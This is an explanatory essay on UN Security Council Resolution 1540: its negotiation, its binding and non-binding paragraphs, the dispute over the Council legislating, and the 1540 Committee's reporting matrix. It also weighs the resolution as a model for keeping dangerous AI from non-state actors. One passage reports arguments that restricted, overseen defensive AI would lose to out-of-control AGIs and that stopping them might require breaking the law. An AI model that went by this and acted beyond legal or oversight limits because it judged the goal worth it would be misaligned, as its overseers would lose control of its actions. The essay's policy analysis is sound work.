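# Security Council Resolution 1540 as a model for keeping dangerous AI from non-state actors

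## What Resolution 1540 is and what problem it might solve for AI

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) obliges every UN member state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from individuals and groups that act without any state's lawful authority. The Security Council adopted it by consensus on 28 April 2004. The Council's five permanent members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, all had nuclear weapons and were rivals in several respects, yet they agreed that private individuals and groups should not have weapons of mass destruction. Governments now have a comparable worry about artificial intelligence. The most capable systems could help a handful of people do damage that once took the resources of a state, and the two countries that build most of those systems are also rivals.

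### Weapons treaties and private hands

Before 2004, most of the international law on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons came from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Their drafters had states in mind. Ahlström concluded in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that with the possible exception of the chemical treaty they were "not equipped to deal with non-state actors". The chemical treaty requires each party to make it a crime for individuals to acquire or use chemical weapons. The biological treaty has a similar but less detailed clause, and the nuclear treaty has no such detailed provision. Membership also differed from treaty to treaty, which the Stimson Center argued in *The Implementation of UN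 Security Council Resolution 1540* left an uneven patchwork. The legal consequences for a person who cultured a pathogen or brokered centrifuge parts depended a good deal on the country where that person worked.

The danger was already real in 1995, when the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Yet, as Ahlström recounts, private acquisition of such weapons reached the international agenda only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The exposure in 2003 of a private nuclear supply network under the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan then raised concern about sellers too.

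The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all member states, so no state had to sign or ratify anything. States must not support non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must pass and enforce laws that ban non-state actors from making, acquiring or using them. They must also control "related materials", meaning the equipment, materials and technology that could be used to make the weapons. The resolution defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state in the activity concerned, so the term covers profit-seeking dealers as well as terrorists. The 1540 Committee, made up of all Council members, monitors how states carry out these duties and records the measures each state has in place in a standard grid called the matrix. The Committee's mandate runs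 until 30 November 2032, according to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

### Frontier models, open weights and small groups

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model that leads today will be ordinary before long, and people who could not get access to it when it was new may later get access to an equally capable one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review backed by 29 governments, estimates that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of what that money buys is contained in the model's weights, the numerical parameters that are set during training and used to turn a user's request into an answer.

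Whoever holds a model's weights controls the model. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through an application or a programming interface. This lets it filter what goes in and comes out, close the accounts of people who misuse the service, and fix a flaw for all users at once. The company's servers and the chips that run the models are both control points, meaning inputs or channels where someone can grant or refuse a capability, and where a state can do so through regulation.

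The developer of an open-weight model cannot control who uses it after release. Anyone can download the weights, run them on private machines and alter them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists benefits of this openness, including access for researchers and for countries that could never afford to train a leading model. But a user can also retrain the model on harmful examples, or undo the training that made it refuse dangerous requests, without the developer seeing it. Release is also irreversible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which significantly hinders casual misuse, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. Theft of a company's private weights would have much the same result, except that the thief would have a more capable model.

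*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), a statement by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. If that gap holds, a capability that a company guards today will be available for download within a year.

Governments fear what small actors might do with AI. A small actor is a person or group with far fewer resources than a major state, which includes most non-state actors but not very large companies. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, part of a collection by American and Chinese participants in a dialogue on AI and national security, uses the term "malicious uplift" for AI amplifying what a group can already do or giving it an ability it lacked the knowledge or money to acquire. Aum Shinrikyo carried out its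 attack with limited expertise. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI could give a similar sect step-by-step help in designing a pathogen, finding the materials and spreading the result. Because pathogens replicate, even a small release could cause a large outbreak.

The evidence for this fear is uneven. Casper and colleagues report that models now outperform PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse from their models. They add that other developers are about to release similarly capable models with open weights. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international group of experts who warned in April 2026 that AI is lowering the expertise such misuse requires. But failing to rule out a risk does not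 show that a novice could build a weapon, and laboratory work takes skills that written tests do not measure. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in the same collection, sees the greatest danger where AI assistance is combined with weak laboratory oversight and easy access to materials across borders.

There is more evidence about cyberattacks. New models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 percent, according to Casper and colleagues. Finding a vulnerability helps whoever acts on it first. Owners of a web browser can fix it within days, but power grids and water plants often run old software that is hard to take offline, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that known flaws there can go unfixed for years.

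### The restricted defender

Better AI can help defenders counter attackers who use AI, but responsible defenders limit their systems because an AI agent that can act across a network can also break the network or do something its owner never wanted. The principles that accompany the Singapore Consensus therefore include least privilege (an agent gets only the access its task needs), interruptibility and human oversight. A restricted defender is one whose AI has been deliberately kept from some abilities or actions for safety. An unrestricted system has no such limits, and an attacker who downloads an open-weight model and strips out its refusals has something close to one.

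Suppose a hospital's defensive AI detects an intrusion at three in the morning. Its operators don't allow it to shut down the ward systems without a doctor's approval, or to break into the attacking machine, which may belong to an innocent third party. The attacker's AI has neither restriction. Each limit on the defender is sensible on its own, but together they slow its response and leave it with fewer options than the attacker.

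Several writers describe a starker version of the problem, involving much more capable AI. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Byrnes argues that well-behaved AGIs would in many scenarios fail to stop badly behaved ones, partly because attack is easier than defense and partly because people would not trust even the good systems with enough freedom to act. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI that follows its owners' wishes must also obey the law, because its owners are liable for what it does, and that stopping a dangerous AI might require breaking the law. The defender also can't count on being the only one with its technology. One contributor to the discussion of *If we solve alignment, do we die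 anyway?* expects that, if progress is gradual, other systems about as capable will soon follow the first.

No experiment has tested these arguments about possible systems, and they don't establish how large the handicap would be. Whether a defender could absorb it depends a good deal on the attacker. A state facing a rival with roughly equal AI and resources may have no margin to do so. Against a small group with an older model and a few rented chips, a major state could use far more computing power, more staff and better models, and might win comfortably while keeping all its safety limits.

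### An argument in three steps

Hence the attraction of an arrangement that would leave only the small group to deal with. The argument for it runs as follows.

1. The major powers restrain themselves, or deter one another, from using their most dangerous AI against each other.
2. Each power denies dangerous AI to everyone under its jurisdiction.
3. The defender then faces only weak attackers, and can hold them off with AI that remains restricted.

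Deterrence leaves an opponent's capability intact and works by discouraging its use. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), it therefore needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behavior. A government with cities and an economy to lose fits that description better than a sect bent on catastrophe or an attacker who expects never to be identified. Denial keeps the dangerous capability out of someone's hands, so it does not depend on what that person wants or fears. (This differs from "deterrence by denial", which means defenses so good that an attack is not worth trying.) Denial does little to stop a major power, which can build the capability itself.

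Hendrycks and colleagues make the same division, using deterrence to constrain the intent of superpowers and nonproliferation to limit the capabilities of terrorists. They describe a standoff between superpowers, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each state is supposed to hold back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centers. For terrorists, they propose tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights against theft and having AI companies block malicious use. Their category of "rogue actors" also includes small pariah states, which Resolution 1540 does not treat as non-state actors.

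Every country that could supply the capability has to deny it to non-state groups, or a group refused in one country will go to another. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" in the case of the United States and China. Uneven national laws left the same gap in weapons control before 2004, which is why a duty on all states looks attractive. If denial works and the powers also keep to their restraint, no peer rival is attacking and anyone who might still attack has only weak systems, so the defender can accept its own limits.

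Resilience, the third way to meet a threat, plays only a small part in this argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word for a society's ability to withstand a shock, keep working through it, repair the damage and adjust afterwards. One example is a tested plan for restoring a hospital's records after a cyberattack, which is useful whoever the attacker was. The categories overlap. The same report counts the screening of synthetic DNA orders as a resilience measure, though it is plainly denial when a supplier refuses a would-be poisoner's order. Casper and colleagues gave resilience its own section in 2026 because growing misuse had shown that prevention was insufficient. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of relying on it too heavily, since an engineered disease would spread far faster than a cure could be developed.

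Of these three steps, Resolution 1540 supplies only the denial. Its definition of a non-state actor excludes anyone working under a state's lawful authority, so the ban doesn't cover a scientist in a government weapons laboratory. The Security Council also decided that the resolution would not alter the rights and obligations of parties to the three weapons treaties, one of which recognizes the five permanent members as nuclear-weapon states. Ahlström points out that the paragraph urging states to strengthen those treaties omits their other half, disarmament by the states that already have the weapons. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) reports that some other governments asked during the negotiations whether the text would legitimize possession by a select few. Later drafts added references to disarmament, but only in the preamble, which creates no duties.

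Mutual assured destruction, the knowledge that any nuclear attack would bring one in return, already helped restrain the nuclear powers from attacking one another. That standoff was decades old by 2004, so the Council could take it for granted and turn to everyone else.

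## How the resolution was agreed and what it requires

The negotiations took seven months, and until March 2004 only the Council's five permanent members formally took part. Governments disputed how much the Council could order other states to do and whether the United States would gain new authority to stop ships at sea, but none argued that terrorists should be able to get weapons of mass destruction.

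### From September 11 to the first drafts

Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council adopted Resolution 1373, which ordered every state to take measures against terrorism. Before that, as Ahlström explains, the Council had mainly used its Chapter VII powers against a particular threat in a particular place. Resolution 1373 imposed general duties on all states, and a committee monitored their compliance. In early 2003, according to Datan, the United Kingdom suggested to its European Union partners that a similar committee be created for proliferation (the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons).

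On 23 September 2003, President George W. Bush publicly proposed to the UN General Assembly that the Security Council pass a resolution requiring every state to make proliferation a crime, enforce strict export controls and secure dangerous materials within its borders. The proposal was surprising because his administration tended to distrust multilateral institutions. Brookings (2016) describes this distrust and quotes the American official John Bolton, later ambassador to the UN, as saying that a Council resolution or a treaty was fine "if you have unlimited time". The administration preferred coalitions of countries that would follow its lead, such as the Proliferation Security Initiative, which Bush had announced in May 2003 and whose members work together to intercept weapons shipments. But the Security Council can oblige every state to change its laws, which a coalition can't do.

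While the five permanent members were negotiating, the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the scientist revered in Pakistan as the father of its nuclear bomb, showed them what private suppliers could do. Early in 2004 Pakistan admitted that Khan had smuggled nuclear secrets to North Korea, among others, as China Daily's *UN council unanimously adopts terrorist arms ban* (2004) reported. According to Datan, investigators traced one shipment of centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia through Khan's network to a German-owned ship, the BBC China. The United States and its partners stopped the cargo on its way to Libya. (A centrifuge spins uranium gas to concentrate the form of uranium that reactors and, at higher concentrations, bombs need.) Bush described the case in a speech in February 2004 and again urged the Council to pass the resolution quickly.

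However, the case is an awkward fit for the eventual resolution. The customer for those parts was a government, and Khan's dealings were so closely tied to the Pakistani state that Datan finds it unclear whether the resolution's definition of a non-state actor would have covered them. The definition covers people who act without official permission, so it is hard to apply to a supplier who can plausibly claim to have it.

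The five permanent members had a first draft in October 2003, and by December new versions were appearing as often as every three or four days. The talks were closed, but drafts reached other governments and campaign groups, partly because the negotiators knew how sensitive the subject was. Between 16 and 19 December the drafters added the words "Acting under Chapter VII" to the paragraphs on national laws and domestic controls. By January those words covered every operative paragraph (the numbered paragraphs after the preamble). The change alarmed many governments outside the talks because Chapter VII contains the Council's powers to impose sanctions and authorize force.

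### What the five permanent members gained and dropped

The December drafts called on states to cooperate to prevent "and if necessary interdict" shipments that would contribute to proliferation. Interdicting a shipment means stopping it in transit, which can involve boarding a foreign ship. Ahlström reports that the United States wanted the Council to authorize such seizures because international law allows few of them on the high seas. China objected, and according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Nonproliferation Resolution Advances at UN*, the United States reportedly had to work hardest to win it over. However, an American official said that everybody had objected to something at some point.

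The word "interdict" appeared in the January and February drafts but not in the one the United States presented to the full Council on 24 March 2004. China was the last of the five permanent members to agree, and did so only after the word was removed. Reporters asked the American ambassador, John Negroponte, that day whether the United States had dropped it in exchange for China's acceptance. According to the transcript in the Acronym Institute's *US introduces Draft Resolution on Non-Proliferation into the UN Security Council* (2004), he responded by asking for other questions. The record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004) shows that China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, said on 22 April that the reference had been removed at the Chinese delegation's request.

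In its place, paragraph 10 of the final text calls on states to "take cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking", within their own laws and international law. The United States probably lost less than the argument over one word suggests. The December wording also only called on states to act, within the limits of international law, so it would hardly have given any navy a new right to board ships. But it would have given the Proliferation Security Initiative something close to the Council's endorsement. Negroponte said that nothing in the new text prevented the Initiative from continuing, and after the vote the American delegate, James Cunningham, invited all states to join it. Cuba feared that some states would claim the Council's approval for intercepting ships anyway, because the text was so ambiguous.

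The United States got all three things Bush had asked for, in binding form. Russia, which counted itself among the initiators, wanted action against the black market in weapons and an assurance that peaceful trade and scientific cooperation could continue. Britain and France pressed for a follow-up committee of Council members, which France thought would reassure states worried about coercion. The United States at first resisted any such committee and, according to Datan, accepted the final version only two weeks before the vote. China kept the word "interdict" out of the text and secured language protecting peaceful use of technology. It voted for the resolution but, unlike the other four permanent members, did not sponsor it.

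The resolution did not require any of the five permanent members to give up weapons. The early drafts did not mention disarmament, which Datan finds odd because such references are fairly standard in similar documents. Datan thinks the American and British drafters most likely expected other states to demand a reference to disarmament and left it out so they could offer it as a concession.

### What the other states objected to

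The resolution needed nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto, so once the five permanent members had agreed, four more votes would have been enough. The sponsors wanted all fifteen. France told the Council that the text would have more effect if states outside the Council understood it, since those states would have to carry it out. According to Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD*, American officials wanted the vote before Pakistan took over the Council's presidency from Germany in May, because Pakistan was the member most uneasy about the text.

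The Council held an open debate on 22 April at the request of Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland. More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak, and the Council's president, Gunter Pleuger of Germany, asked each to keep to four minutes. Nearly all supported the aim, but many disliked the method or what the draft left out.

Pakistan had particular reasons for worry. It had nuclear weapons but had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not recognize it as a nuclear-weapon state, and the Khan affair was only months old. Its ambassador, Munir Akram, told the meeting that Pakistan could readily carry out the main duties. Akram's objections, as the UN Security Council record sets them out, were to the authority behind them:

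- The Council had no clear right to prescribe laws to states, least of all when five of its members kept nuclear weapons and could veto any action.
- A text supposedly about non-state actors placed its obligations on states, including some that might affect their self-defense.
- The threat was real but not imminent, so Chapter VII did not apply, and citing it might later be used to justify force.
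- The Council reserved the right to take further decisions, which could extend the resolution beyond non-state actors.
- The proposed committee was unnecessary and might be used to harass countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- The definitions were unclear, and states outside the suppliers' clubs should not have to accept lists that those clubs had drawn up.

The fear about force had some basis. In March 2004 a spokesman at the American mission to the UN had confirmed to Arms Control Today that a government failing to comply might face the threat of sanctions or military action. The United States and the United Kingdom had also recently invaded Iraq, arguing that an existing Council resolution gave them sufficient authority, and other Council members had disagreed. In the April debate the British delegate, Adam Thomson, gave an assurance that the new resolution authorized no enforcement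 action and that any such action would need a fresh Council decision.

The sponsors revised the draft three times, and Pakistan won a good deal of protective wording. They added "henceforth" to the preamble, which Pakistan took to mean that the resolution would not apply to anything before its adoption. Arms Control Today interprets this as protection from pressure over Khan. The March draft stressed the importance of "all states" adopting the weapons treaties, but the final text refers only to states that are already parties. The sponsors also grouped the binding paragraphs together to distinguish them clearly from the non-binding ones. After voting in favor, Akram told the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) that Pakistan would not accept inspections of its nuclear facilities and would keep developing its nuclear and missile forces.

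India, which also had nuclear weapons outside the treaty, was not on the Council. It agreed about the danger and had led two General Assembly resolutions on keeping such weapons from terrorists. But its representative said that the Council was taking on ever wider powers to legislate, and asked who would "monitor the monitors". India also did not think the Council should set the rules for export controls, which in its experience had often kept useful technology from responsible countries while failing to stop real proliferators. It would not accept duties arising from treaties it had not signed.

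Malaysia spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries that belong to no great-power bloc. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting (Resumption 1)* (2004), the movement welcomed the effort but wanted the resolution to address disarmament alongside non-proliferation, define its terms more clearly and avoid using Chapter VII. It also wanted a treaty on the same subject to be negotiated eventually. Brazil suggested avoiding the word "non-proliferation" because the old treaties tied it to promises of disarmament, and preferred to speak of "non-access, non-transfer and non-availability" of weapons to non-state actors.

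The sponsors added two references to disarmament to the preamble. They added the first before the debate, and Iran called it cosmetic. They added the second after the debate, in a paragraph encouraging states to carry out the disarmament treaties they had joined. Germany said it would have liked the operative part to cover disarmament as well.

All fifteen members voted in favor on 28 April. The adopted text was stricter than the March draft in one respect. The draft, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, only called on states to refrain from supporting non-state actors who sought the weapons, while the adopted text makes this a binding duty. The objectors obtained limits on how others could read the resolution but didn't weaken its main obligations.

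### Orders and requests in the text

The verb at the start of a paragraph determines its legal force. Ahlström explains that states have an obligation under international law when the Council "decides" something, but that it is only recommending when it "calls upon" or "invites" them to act. Five of the twelve operative paragraphs contain substantive decisions, and only the first three of those impose obligations on states concerning weapons or materials.

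Paragraph 1 forbids states from giving any form of support to non-state actors who try to develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. Ahlström reads "any form" as covering money and technology as well as finished weapons.

Paragraph 2 requires each state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their means of delivery. The laws must also cover anyone who attempts, assists or finances these activities or takes part as an accomplice. Because the paragraph requires "laws", most countries have to involve their parliaments. Some governments complained that their legislators would be under an international duty to pass a law before they had debated it.

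Paragraph 3 is the most demanding. It deals with the materials and equipment from which someone could make a weapon, and requires four kinds of control:

- keeping account of such items and securing them in production, use, storage and transport;
- protecting them physically;
- policing borders against illicit trafficking and brokering;
- controlling exports, transit, trans-shipment (moving goods from one vessel to another on the way) and re-export, together with related financing and transport, checking who the end user is, and punishing violations.

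These controls are meant to prevent proliferation generally, so they also matter when the buyer is a foreign government. Each must be "appropriate" and "effective", but the resolution defines neither word. This gave states with very different legal systems room to comply in their own way, which helped win votes. It also means two governments can do quite different amounts and both say they have complied.

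Paragraph 4 creates the 1540 Committee and asks, but does not require, states to send it a first report within six months. Paragraph 5 says that the resolution leaves the three weapons treaties unaffected. Without that paragraph, the resolution could have overridden them, because under Article 103 of the UN Charter a state's Charter obligations take priority over its other treaties.

Paragraphs 6 to 10 are recommendations and carry only political weight, although Chapter VII covers the whole text. Paragraph 6 calls on states to draw up national lists of controlled goods where necessary, and paragraph 7 invites states that can help to assist those lacking the laws, experience or money. Paragraph 8 urges states to support and carry out the treaties they have joined, work with the international agencies, and inform industry and the public of their obligations. Paragraph 9 calls for dialogue,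 and paragraph 10 for cooperation against trafficking, which replaced interdiction in the text. Rich countries therefore have no legal duty to pay for the border controls that poor countries are legally required to build.

A footnote to the resolution defines three terms "for the purpose of this resolution only". A non-state actor is someone acting without a state's lawful authority. "Means of delivery" covers missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems capable of delivering the weapons and specially designed to do so. Iran pointed out that this leaves out fighter aircraft. An ordinary commercial drone also seems to fall outside the definition, since it wasn't designed to deliver the weapons.

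The term "related materials" covers only items that fall under "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or appear on national control lists. The arrangements are informal groups of exporting countries, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, that agree on what to control. The resolution does not name them, and Ahlström notes that it does not specify whose national list counts either. South Africa warned the Council that without a common list, countries would end up with many different ones. It added that the controls might affect hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics, which use many of the same materials for ordinary purposes.

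### A machine part on its way to a buyer

A dual-use item has both civilian and weapons uses. Suppose a factory makes a precision bearing that would work in either ordinary industrial machinery or a uranium centrifuge. A broker in a second country arranges the sale, the bearing changes ships at a port in a third, and the buyer is in a fourth.

A factory's bearings count as "related materials" under the resolution if they are on the country's control list or covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement. The government must then ensure that the factory accounts for its stock and protects it from theft. It must also control exports of the bearings and have some way to check who will finally use them. If neither applies, the government may conclude that it has nothing to control, even though a neighboring country requires a license for the same bearings.

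A broker may arrange a sale without ever handling the goods, so older controls that looked only at goods crossing a border could miss brokers entirely. This is why paragraph 3 mentions brokering and the financing of exports. The broker's government must try to detect and stop illicit deals. If a broker helps a buyer knowing that the buyer wants to build a weapon, that should also be a crime under the laws that paragraph 2 requires.

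At the port, the third country has to control transit and trans-shipment and maintain border checks that can find illicit cargo, even if it makes no such goods itself. The Philippines opened the April debate by remarking that it had no such weapons to proliferate yet would bear the same obligations as countries that produced them. The work is considerable for a busy port. Singapore, whose law on sensitive goods had taken effect in January 2003, told the Council that in the previous year it had intercepted several shipments of items that could be used to make chemical weapons or missiles.

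The resolution requires less of states while the ship is between ports. If somebody discovers the buyer's plan when the ship is on the high seas, paragraph 10 calls on states to cooperate, consistent with international law, but it does not give a passing warship the right to board.

The fourth country must have a law against private acquisition of nuclear weapons, and its government must not help the buyer get one. If the buyer is that government, the prohibition in paragraph 2 does not apply, because a government is not a non-state actor. Its limits then come mainly from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, if it has joined. The export and transit controls along the route still apply, so the resolution could obstruct a supplier like Khan even when the customer was a state.

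South Africa raised a practical difficulty that no wording could solve. An export license application is unlikely to name a terrorist organization, because the buyer will use a front company. The official reviewing the application then needs to find out who is behind the company, and that depends on intelligence that another country may not share. The resolution encourages cooperation in general terms but does not require states to share intelligence.

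### The Council as a world legislature

The most serious objection was that the Council should not be making law for all states. Treaties bind only the states that choose to join them, usually after negotiations open to all, but here fifteen states, five of them with a veto, were writing general rules for 191. Iran and Egypt denied that the Charter gave the Council this power. Indonesia held that a state could take on legal obligations only voluntarily. Nepal said the Council should resist acting as "a world legislature, a world administration and a world court rolled into one".

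Some supporters more or less conceded that the Council was legislating. Spain, a sponsor, said openly that it was doing so for the entire international community, and gave that as a reason to seek consensus. Others disagreed. France said the Council was setting goals and leaving each state to choose its own laws and penalties. Pakistan relied on a similar reading when it voted in favor, while repeating that the Council could not legislate for the world. The French argument has some merit, since the text dictates no particular statute or sentence. But, as the objectors pointed out, a government must now have a law against non-state actors acquiring weapons of mass destruction, even if it does not want one.

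The sponsors mainly replied that existing treaties had left a gap and that there was no time to fill it by negotiating a new one. Several governments accepted this as grounds for a single exception. Algeria's ambassador, Abdallah Baali, agreed that the Charter does not authorize the Council to legislate, but thought the Council should act in an exceptional manner because no binding rules existed and the threat was grave. The Philippines, South Korea and Jordan took much the same position. Switzerland accepted that the Council could legislate, but only in exceptional circumstances and in response to an urgent need, and wanted the measures to be provisional. Singapore would have preferred a treaty but said that negotiations could take years.

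Pakistan disputed both halves of this argument. It thought that existing treaties already required most of the necessary laws, and that terrorists were much less likely to obtain nuclear weapons than chemical or biological ones. The sponsors had the better case on the first point, because only the chemical treaty dealt with individuals in any detail.

Some evidence also supports the claim about time. When the Council began its work, states were already negotiating a convention on nuclear terrorism alone in the General Assembly, and Datan records that they took seven years to agree on a text, on 1 April 2005. But they agreed on it less than a year after the Council adopted Resolution 1540, so a treaty was slow but possible.

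Ahlström concludes that nothing in the Charter makes the resolution manifestly beyond the Council's powers (*ultra vires*). Article 39 lets the Council determine that something is a threat to the peace. The Charter does not define such a threat, and its wording does not confine the Council to specific situations, even if the Council's earlier practice did. Article 41 lists measures short of force that the Council may order, and the list is not exhaustive. The Council had already created general obligations in other fields, and the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had found this compatible with the Charter.

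A narrower argument against the Council's authority is that the Charter gives the Council and the General Assembly only a power to recommend on armaments in general. The International Court of Justice also held in 1986 that states are bound only by the arms limits they have accepted. This objection seems stronger against a resolution that cut states' own arsenals than against Resolution 1540, which does not limit those arsenals. If the Council did exceed its powers, Ahlström, citing the legal scholar Talmon among others, considers it open to debate whether states would have to obey. On this view, the practical test is whether governments carry out the resolution, because doing so amounts to accepting it.

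Critics objected to more than the resolution's legality. Resolution 1373 had drawn on the text of a treaty against terrorist financing that states had recently negotiated. Resolution 1540 had no such treaty behind it and required more of states, and Datan thinks this weakened its political legitimacy. Several governments tried to make up for this by treating the resolution as a stopgap. The Non-Aligned Movement, Algeria and Nigeria wanted a negotiated agreement to follow, and Pakistan hoped one would soon relieve the Council of its "exceptional responsibilities". But the sponsors put no expiry date on the obligations. They limited only the committee's term, to two years, and the Council has since extended it. At a second open debate, in February 2007, Indonesia was still uneasy about the Council's legislative role, according to Ray Acheson of Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group.

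Mexico told the Council it was concerned about the precedent for "other new issues on the world agenda". Artificial intelligence would be such an issue, and a resolution on it would meet the same objection from states that had no part in drafting it. It would also pass only if none of the five permanent members vetoed it. In *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years* (2024), the Stimson Center looked back on the vote and found it hard to imagine such unified action amid today's geopolitical tensions.

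## How compliance is checked and what the record shows

The 1540 Committee checks compliance mostly by reading states' own reports on their laws and controls, which its experts enter in a standard form. The resolution gives no one the right to inspect a laboratory or a port without the host government's invitation, and it sets no penalty for a false or missing report. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does send inspectors to check what states promised in the nuclear treaty, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does the same for the chemical treaty, but those promises cover only part of what Resolution 1540 requires.

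### From national reports to the matrix

The Council asked for first reports within six months, by late October 2004. According to the UN 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025), 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent one by November 2025, and the Committee had written again to the other eight that September. The total makes the record look slightly better than it is, because a state counts as having reported no matter how old its report is. Liberia, for example, last reported in 2013, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs newsletter *1540er Issue #4* (2026).

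The experts enter this information in the matrix and can also draw on other official sources. The matrix's rows follow the duties in the first three operative paragraphs, such as banning private acquisition of the weapons or controlling exports, and it treats nuclear, chemical and biological weapons separately. The experts note whether a state has a relevant law and whether that law carries penalties, and the government can comment on the result. A country might have an entry for its ban on private nuclear weapons but none for the security of pathogens in transport. The Committee describes the matrix as a reference tool and says it does not measure compliance.

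The exercise still has some value. The Stimson Center says that the matrix helps governments understand what the resolution requires of them, and that reporting makes ministries coordinate. A foreign ministry can't complete the form without asking customs, health and finance officials what they do.

Each state may also name a point of contact, an official who handles questions about the resolution, and 157 had done so by March 2026. However, the Stimson Center describes a 2020 survey that reached the contacts of 105 states and got 34 replies. Many who replied had difficulty with reporting and were unclear about their role.

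### Help for states that ask

A government that lacks lawyers, scanners or trained customs officers can send the Committee a request for assistance, and the Committee tries to match it with a donor. In November 2025 the Committee listed 46 states and 20 international and regional organizations that offered help. It had received five new requests that year.

The Stimson Center wrote in 2024 that states struggled to get help through this channel, despite repeated attempts to streamline it. In November 2024, the Committee approved a revised procedure meant to share requests faster. States made five requests in most of a year, so demand for the new procedure does not seem heavy, although some governments probably go straight to donors they already know.

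Costa Rica is one example of this help. A committee of the Organization of American States led a first workshop there in August 2025 on a national plan for carrying out the resolution. UNODA organized a second in April 2026, with German funding, for more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and other institutions. The shipping company DHL explained how it screens customers and cargo. Costa Rica will gain a list of priorities and contacts between officials, both of which are useful, but the process will not test its border controls. Such plans are voluntary, and 39 states had submitted one by November 2025.

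### How one member can stop the experts

The Group of Experts has places for nine specialists, whom the UN Secretary-General appoints in consultation with the Committee. According to the Stimson Center, the group has no agreed mandate to approach a state unprompted, unlike the experts of the Council's other committees. It is also not allowed to tell a state directly how best to carry out the resolution, or to work out systematically where the greatest risks lie. A country with a large chemical industry and a busy port therefore gets no official advice to start with those. It tends to start with its existing priorities or with whatever a donor is willing to fund.

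Any of the fifteen Council members can block even modest activities by the Committee's experts. *Non-Proliferation* (2026), by Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council's work, explains that the experts' proposals go to the Committee under a no-objection procedure, so a proposal goes ahead only if no member objects. At a Council briefing in November 2025, the United States complained that a single member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings.

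The United States wants the experts to have a standing mandate, so that they do not need approval for each action. It argued in 2022 that no other Council body worked under "such self-defeating constraints", according to Security Council Report's *August 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Russia wants the Committee to direct the experts closely. It warned in March 2024 that control and oversight functions could turn the Committee into a tool for interfering in states' internal affairs.

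Russia's position has some support in the history of the resolution. In 2004 Pakistan and others feared that the Committee would harass states, and a body with the right to investigate them might not have won all fifteen votes in the Council. But the arrangement makes even uncontroversial work slow. In 2011 the Council asked the Committee to consider writing a technical guide to help states carry out the resolution. The Committee adopted its first guide, a voluntary one on export controls, in September 2025, according to the UN 1540 Committee's activity log, *What's New?* (2025).

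UNODA has partly worked around the problem by working with regional coordinators, who train officials and visit governments outside the Committee's procedures. The Stimson Center says this keeps a single Council member from blocking work on matters such as standards of performance. The coordinators still depend on invitations and voluntary funding.

### Seven mandates and an empty chair

The Council has extended the Committee's original two-year mandate six times.

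| Resolution | Adopted | Committee's mandate runs to |
|---|---|---|
| 1540 | April 2004 | April 2006 |
| 1673 | April 2006 | April 2008 |
| 1810 | April 2008 | April 2011 |
| 1977 | April 2011 | April 2021 |
| 2572 | April 2021 | February 2022 |
| 2622 | February 2022 | November 2022 |
| 2663 | November 2022 | 30 November 2032 |

The two short extensions in 2021 and 2022 gave the Committee time to finish a review that the pandemic had delayed. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022) describes difficult negotiations over the long renewal that followed. Mexico, then the Committee's chair, proposed an annex setting out what the experts should do. Russia objected to the annex and to a paragraph on women's participation in the Committee's work. Like Russia, China and India preferred to settle the experts' role inside the Committee. Mexico replaced the annex with an instruction to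 the Committee to review its own guidelines, and moved the paragraph on women's participation to the preamble, where it creates no duties. Russia then withdrew a rival draft that would have extended the mandate and changed little else, and all fifteen Council members voted for Mexico's text.

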